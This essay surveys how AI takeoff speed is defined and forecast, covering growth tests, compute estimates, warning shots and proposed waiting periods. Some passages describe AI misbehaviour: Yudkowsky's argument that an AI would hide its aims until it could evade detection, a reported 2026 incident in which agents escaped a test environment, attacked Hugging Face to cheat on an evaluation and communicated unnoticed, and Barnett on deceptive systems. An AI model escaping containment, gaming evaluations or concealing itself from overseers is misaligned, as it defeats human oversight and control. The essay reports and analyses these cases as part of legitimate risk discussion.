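Even if the economy booms, output may be a poor guide to the speed of AI progress. One reason is that measured output depends on which goods are counted. If AI makes half of a $100 basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged, the basket costs $55. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50. The goods affected by AI are a thousand times cheaper in the second case than in the first, but the same money buys only 10% more baskets. Measured output doesn't quite double in either case.

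*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve at a steady pace but be too small a part of the economy to show up in total output until late. Christiano replied in the comments with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, since the total then goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3 over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total has almost doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

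In this model, whether the takeoff counts as fast or slow depends on the growth rate of AI output. If AI output grows *r*-fold each year and human output is held at 1, the one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches 1/(*r* − 2). With *r* = 5, AI output is then a third of human output, so total output has grown by about a third in the preceding four years and the takeoff is fast. With *r* = 2.5, AI output is then twice human output, so total output has almost tripled and the takeoff is clearly slow. AI output grows smoothly in all three cases.

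Christiano thought real takeoffs would be slower than this model implies, because people and AI working together should produce more than the sum of what each produces alone, and because new computers take time to build. But AI systems might work mainly on AI research, which would speed up progress while AI's share of the wider economy was still small. He had first given fast takeoff a 30% chance and now gave it 40–50%, but almost all of that was for scenarios close to the boundary with slow takeoff. He gave very abrupt ones less than a 10% chance. He also accepted that whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow can depend on how AI research is valued.

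Kokotajlo objected that output may not track what people want to know. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and this could come years before growth speeds up. European powers, for instance, dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before world growth took off.

He described two cases that the test misclassifies by this standard. In one, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, far too much to transform the economy, but is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. The point of no return passes quietly, and output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as "slow". In the other, profitable AI products and smaller failures have alarmed everyone for years, but deployment takes so long that growth then jumps from 3% to 300%, and the takeoff counts as "fast".

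Kokotajlo expects superintelligence soon, and he also thinks takeoff will be fast by Christiano's test. He believes output will double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. For takeoff to be slow, weaker systems would have to spread through the economy and double output first, and a few years is not long enough for that. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2031, for example, the four-year doubling would have to begin by January 2027. His forecast of a fast takeoff thus follows largely from his timeline, and someone could accept it without expecting a sudden jump in what AI can do.

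### Davidson's endpoints

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how long takeoff would last. He measured from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, to when it could do all of them. He estimated that AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if people used it wherever it was profitable. He chose this over growth rates as his main measure because bottlenecks could delay the economic effects of even explosive progress. He focused on the time between AI with a huge economic impact and human-level AI because he thought there was more disagreement about it than about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence.

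Davidson measured the gap between these points in "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do everything would need 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20%, though he considered anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. If effective compute grew a little over threefold a year, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years. When he modelled investment in more detail and let AI take over a growing share of the research, his best guess fell to five years. A simulation across the full range of his assumptions gave a median of just under three years.

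Davidson's answer changed a great deal with the endpoints:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Davidson's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI could do 100% | median of about 3 years |
| AI could do 20% of tasks in AI research | AI could do 100% | median of about 5 years |
| AI matches professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI far surpasses them | under a year |
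| AI actually does 20% of economic tasks | AI does over 95% | about 10 years, if the AI is safe to use |

He put the chance of a takeoff under three years at about 50% when he counted tasks across the economy, but at only about 30% when he counted tasks in AI research, including research on hardware. He expected AI research to be easier to automate, so by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than that in research, and progress would be quick. The research clock starts earlier, so it includes slower years. Bostrom's clock covers only the step that Davidson expected to take less than a year, so by Bostrom's definition this takeoff would be moderate at the slowest.

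Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that Davidson's report gives a length in years instead of calling the takeoff slow or fast. Its numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. His median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043, but with updated inputs his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

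### What newer forecasts measure

Some newer forecasts measure takeoff from an event inside an AI company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, starts its model of takeoff at the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using it to write code. The model ends at superintelligence, defined as an AI that is ahead of the top humans in almost every kind of mental work by twice as much as they are ahead of a typical professional.

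In the version from the end of 2025, some simulated takeoffs went from full automation of AI research to superintelligence in months, while others stalled until more computing power became available. For the fastest takeoffs, AI's skill at choosing experiments had to improve faster than new ideas became harder to find. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three years. The group's 2026 update shortened its timelines slightly.

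Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also treat the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They argue that forecasters often talk past each other because some predict what AI will be able to do, others how it will be used in practice, and others how it will transform society. But clearer definitions would not remove all the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

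Other writers measure the effect on technology as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI compressing decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. In Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes a similar measure for physical technology such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. She would count how many years of progress, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year. She thinks world output brings in complications that her argument does not need, though she does not reject it as a measure. The research group Epoch AI still uses it in its GATE model.

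Cotra compares two views of what would follow if AI could do all the intellectual work of science by the middle of 2028. On the fast view, AI improves itself through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also needs robots and automated factories to keep improving, because they make the chips and everything else it depends on. Physical progress therefore speeds up before AI can do all of science, and the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra says a graph of AI's cognitive abilities could rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029 even if a graph of physical technology showed a sudden jump. She prefers the graph of physical technology because it better shows how takeoff would feel to people outside the AI companies.

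## "Short timelines, slow takeoff": continuity, dates and safety

Christiano's growth test can give the same result whether AI arrives in five years or in fifty. But in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that the date of AI's arrival and the speed of takeoff are linked. He wrote that AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI generally smarter than humans) could come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" of these four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Later that year, two writers on LessWrong set out the strongest version of the argument they could, though they did not fully accept it.

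With invented figures, the four combinations look like this:

| Start | Takeoff | Wait for human-level AI | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Slow | 5 years | 5 years |
| Early | Quick | 5 years | 1 month |
| Late | Slow | 25 years | 5 years |
| Late | Quick | 25 years | 1 month |

A late start with a slow takeoff looks best, since it gives people as much time during takeoff as Altman's quadrant does, and twenty more years beforehand. The LessWrong writers agreed but argued that this combination may not be possible, because an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely.

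### The case for starting early

The main reason is *compute overhang*, meaning computing power that exists but nobody is yet using for AI. Suppose a human-level AI needs 10,000 chips. A company that works out how to build one when it owns 10,000 chips can run only one copy until it gets more. If it makes the discovery years later, when it owns 10 million chips, it can run a thousand copies at once.

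Altman also expected companies to coordinate more easily if AGI came soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies led the field. All were Western, most said they took the risks seriously, and they needed so much computing power that they could hardly work in secret.

The last step is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on powerful systems, governments can respond to something that exists, and each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. If moving faster brings human-level AI forward by *a* months but lengthens the takeoff by *b* months, and a month during takeoff is worth *v* months before it, the trade is worthwhile when *vb* is greater than *a*. One LessWrong reader guessed that a six-month pause would shorten the takeoff by about three months, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime. On that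 guess, a pause helps only if *v* is less than 2, but nobody has measured *v*.

Other readers doubted that an early start would slow the takeoff at all. One replied that the speed depends mostly on the technology and that companies cannot simply choose it. Another pointed out that AI developers still had plenty of room to buy more computing power, so there would also be a large overhang if AGI came early. Commercial success adds to this problem because, as *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) describes, revenue from AI pays for ever more infrastructure to run it. If building AI early also brings the hardware forward, the overhang may not shrink much.

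One reader tentatively preferred the opposite quadrant, a late start and a quick takeoff. A late start would leave more time to solve the technical problem, and a quick takeoff would shorten the period in which companies felt pressure to sell unsafe systems. An Alignment Forum commenter on *Planning for AGI and beyond* suspected that Altman's argument might rationalise what he already wanted to do. That suspicion is a reason to ask for better evidence about the overhang, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

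Altman's own text also does not fit the "short timelines, slow takeoff" quadrant exactly. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, but he expected even a transition that began slowly to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages".

### "Slow" heard as "late"

In the discussion on LessWrong, one reader kept taking "slow, continuous takeoff" to mean that AI was a long way off, and found it odd to see "slow" next to "short timelines". One of the writers explained that they were separating how long a takeoff lasts from how smooth it is. The reader then realised that "fast" and "slow" might refer to either of these or to the time before takeoff begins.

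The LessWrong writer Raemon had made the same mistake for a long time. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, he attributed some of the confusion to Christiano, who popularised the term and happened to expect both smoother progress and longer timelines. Raemon thought that a smooth takeoff would probably finish sooner, because AI would help build better AI from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies it seriously to AI research until near the end. He feared that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time.

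Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or else "hard" and "soft". The first pair is clearer, because "soft" in Vinge's sense already refers to duration. One reader took "faster" in Raemon's title to mean a steeper curve, when he meant an earlier finish. That reader suggested "rapid" or "gradual" for the takeoff and "soon" or "late" for its start.

### Continuous and discontinuous

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes how Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures the sharpness of a jump. She counts how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. If a score has been rising by two points a year and one invention adds twenty, the discontinuity is ten years.

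The answer depends on how the forecaster extends the trend. Suppose a score has doubled every year to reach 8, and an invention raises it to 64. That is three years of progress for someone who expects the doubling to continue, but fourteen for someone who expects the score to rise by four points a year, as it did in the year before the invention. The answer also depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)*, a paper from Forethought, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

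Matthew Barnett built on Grace's measure in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). He called a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as past progress would lead people to expect, with no single project leaping far ahead of the rest. He preferred "continuous" to "slow" because he thought the number of months mattered less than whether anyone broke the trend. He counted progress in image generation as both fast and continuous. Image generators went from crude black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photographic ones in late 2018, and each paper made only a small improvement on the last.

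His definition combines two conditions, and one can fail while the other holds. If someone published a breakthrough that every company could use the next day, AI could leap ahead of its trend without any project leaping ahead of the others. Barnett's later survey of definitions also records objections to the word "continuous". Some people preferred "gradual" because a continuous function can still rise very steeply. A takeoff like the Industrial Revolution might also not count as continuous, since extending the trend of the 1700s would not have predicted it. The survey covers about a dozen senses of takeoff and mentions a proposal to measure a takeoff's length by the work needed to make AI safe instead of by elapsed time.

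In his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the main ideas separate names. A takeoff is *fast* if AI moves very rapidly from one level of capability to a much higher one, *discontinuous* if that move is much faster than past trends would predict, and *concentrated* if it leaves one actor or group with far more AI-based power than anyone else. He also distinguished an *intelligence explosion* from *recursive self-improvement*, a term he used only for a particular system that repeatedly improves itself.

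These distinctions rule out several common inferences. A takeoff can be discontinuous but hardly fast, as when a step takes twenty years after past trends suggested it would take a century. It can also be fast and continuous, if past trends suggested two months and the step takes two months. Thousands of AI systems at many companies could cause an intelligence explosion by improving one another, without any one of them rewriting itself. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* similarly divides the subject into four questions, including one that Carlsmith's list leaves out, about how fast the world economy would grow once human-level AI had matured.

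### Smooth but not gentle

Suppose AI capability *A* starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with time in years. The solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). Capability rises without any jumps, reaching 2 after 6 months, 10 after 10.8 months and 100 after 11.9 months, and approaches infinity at the end of the year.

A forecaster who saw capability double in the first six months, and expected it to keep doubling at that rate, would predict a value of 4 at the end of the year. At that rate, capability would take twenty months to rise from 10 to 100, but here it takes about one. By Grace's measure, this forecaster would see a large break in the trend, while someone who knew the equation would see none. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, compared such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but nobody would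 want to ski down.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines which kinds of feedback produce curves like this. Economists often assume that d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*. Growth is then exponential if *r* is 1, and reaches infinity by a definite date if *r* is greater than 1. Real capability would stop following the equation before that date. But growth can be faster than exponential without any such date. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for example, the logarithm of *A* itself grows exponentially, but *A* is finite at all times.

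The paper's main argument concerns *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. The equation with *A*² assumes that every gain feeds back instantly. Suppose instead that each generation takes a year and adds *A*² to the capability of the one before:

| Years | Capability | Multiple of the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
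| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 42 | 7 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43 |

Capability can become infinite by some date only if the time each generation takes shrinks quickly towards zero, however much each generation improves on the last. Training a model or making a chip always takes some time, so the paper treats growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date as the normal case.

The delay makes this takeoff much slower than the smooth one, which passes 1,806 before the end of its first year. But it also makes progress less smooth, because nothing exists between 42 and 1,806. Altman argues as if extra time and smaller steps came together, but this takeoff has more time and a larger step.

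### Warning shots

Many people hope a slow takeoff would bring *warning shots*, visible but survivable failures that prompt people to act before a worse one. Christiano expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". Policymakers would then have time to understand AI and respond.

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that warnings may not come. Nobody flew a small plane into a building and killed a hundred people before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he thought the world would not have reacted in proportion if someone had. An AI could also have its own reasons to give no warning. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would wait, because acting would get it caught. It would strike once it could hide everything, so its behaviour might change suddenly even if its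 abilities improved smoothly.

His second reply was that people may notice a warning and still respond badly. Covid came in fairly predictable waves, but regulators kept to their usual pace and governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories. The comparison fairly challenges the idea that alarm produces good policy, but it is weaker evidence that alarm does nothing, since governments changed a great deal in 2020, though not always in the ways Yudkowsky wanted.

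Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Some people called it a marketing stunt. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task set by humans and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

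Others took the incident much more seriously. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that many people had grown far more alarmed as details emerged. For months, OpenAI had been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it discovered this only after the attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he admitted that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

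So a survivable failure changed at least one company's position within about two months, which supports Christiano's view. But the communication went unnoticed for months, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, and a long period of smaller problems helps only if someone is looking for them.

### Learning from weaker systems

Slow takeoff also offers hope that people can learn what works on weaker AI and apply it to stronger AI. OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing less powerful versions first, so that people would have more than one chance to get AGI right. Barnett argued in more detail that if an AI pretends to be well behaved until it is too strong to correct, a sudden leap would require people to get its values right the first time. In a continuous takeoff, he thought, people could shut down deceptive systems as they appeared, with help from AIs only slightly weaker than the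 new ones. A failure might then look more like a bad product launch than a seizure of power.

But a takeoff can follow its trend and still have large gaps between one system and the next. On the smooth *A*² curve, a company that released a model every month would see a 9% improvement in the first month and a doubling in the eleventh. With yearly generations, each overseen by the one before, the overseer would be half as capable as the new system at first and one forty-third as capable by the fourth generation. An oversight method that worked at first might fail by then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that larger jumps with each release would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power.

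The new system might also be a different kind of AI from its predecessors. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes AI that improves gradually until it is slightly below human level, then crosses a threshold and improves very quickly. Policymakers would probably have noticed AI by then, after years of powerful but narrow systems. Safety methods developed on those systems might still fail, because general AI could work quite differently or be harder to control because it understands more. Christiano could then be right about the years before the threshold and Yudkowsky about what follows. Safety methods will carry over only if the properties they depend on also change gradually, which smooth growth in capability doesn't guarantee.

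### From the date to the pace

AI companies now use these words to describe the present. In early 2025 Altman said on Reddit that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago", according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*. That June he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and called AI's use in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected progress to follow "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

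An exponential curve does look like that from every point, but so does the first part of a curve that soon becomes far steeper. Altman also allowed that AI might do a decade's research in a year or even a month, so his takeoff is gentle mainly in how he expects it to feel. By Bostrom's definition, it could not have started until AI reached roughly human level. Altman also wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", but he then predicted what would happen in 2026 and 2027. Nobody could usefully make such predictions beyond the horizon Vinge had in mind. In July 2026 Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

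Amodei's proposals concern the speed of a process that he believes has already begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, he opposed a pause but wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities. Anthropic said it would begin with 14 days, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

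In the Forethought paper's terms, the wait sets a minimum generation time. If it applied to every improvement, a company could complete the loop at most six times a year with a 60-day wait and four times with a 90-day wait, which would rule out growth to infinity by a fixed date. The wait would not limit how much better each generation could be. That would depend on other parts of Amodei's plan, such as outside testing and the power to block a dangerous model.

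Amodei accepts one premise of Altman's 2023 argument, that time is worth more once powerful systems exist. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the safety of such weak models was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. OpenAI's supporters had used the premise to argue for starting early, but Amodei uses it to argue for going more slowly now.

The wait would probably gain much less time than Amodei hopes. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day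 wait throughout takeoff, it would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland stressed that the figures were very uncertain. He welcomed the proposal, but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China.
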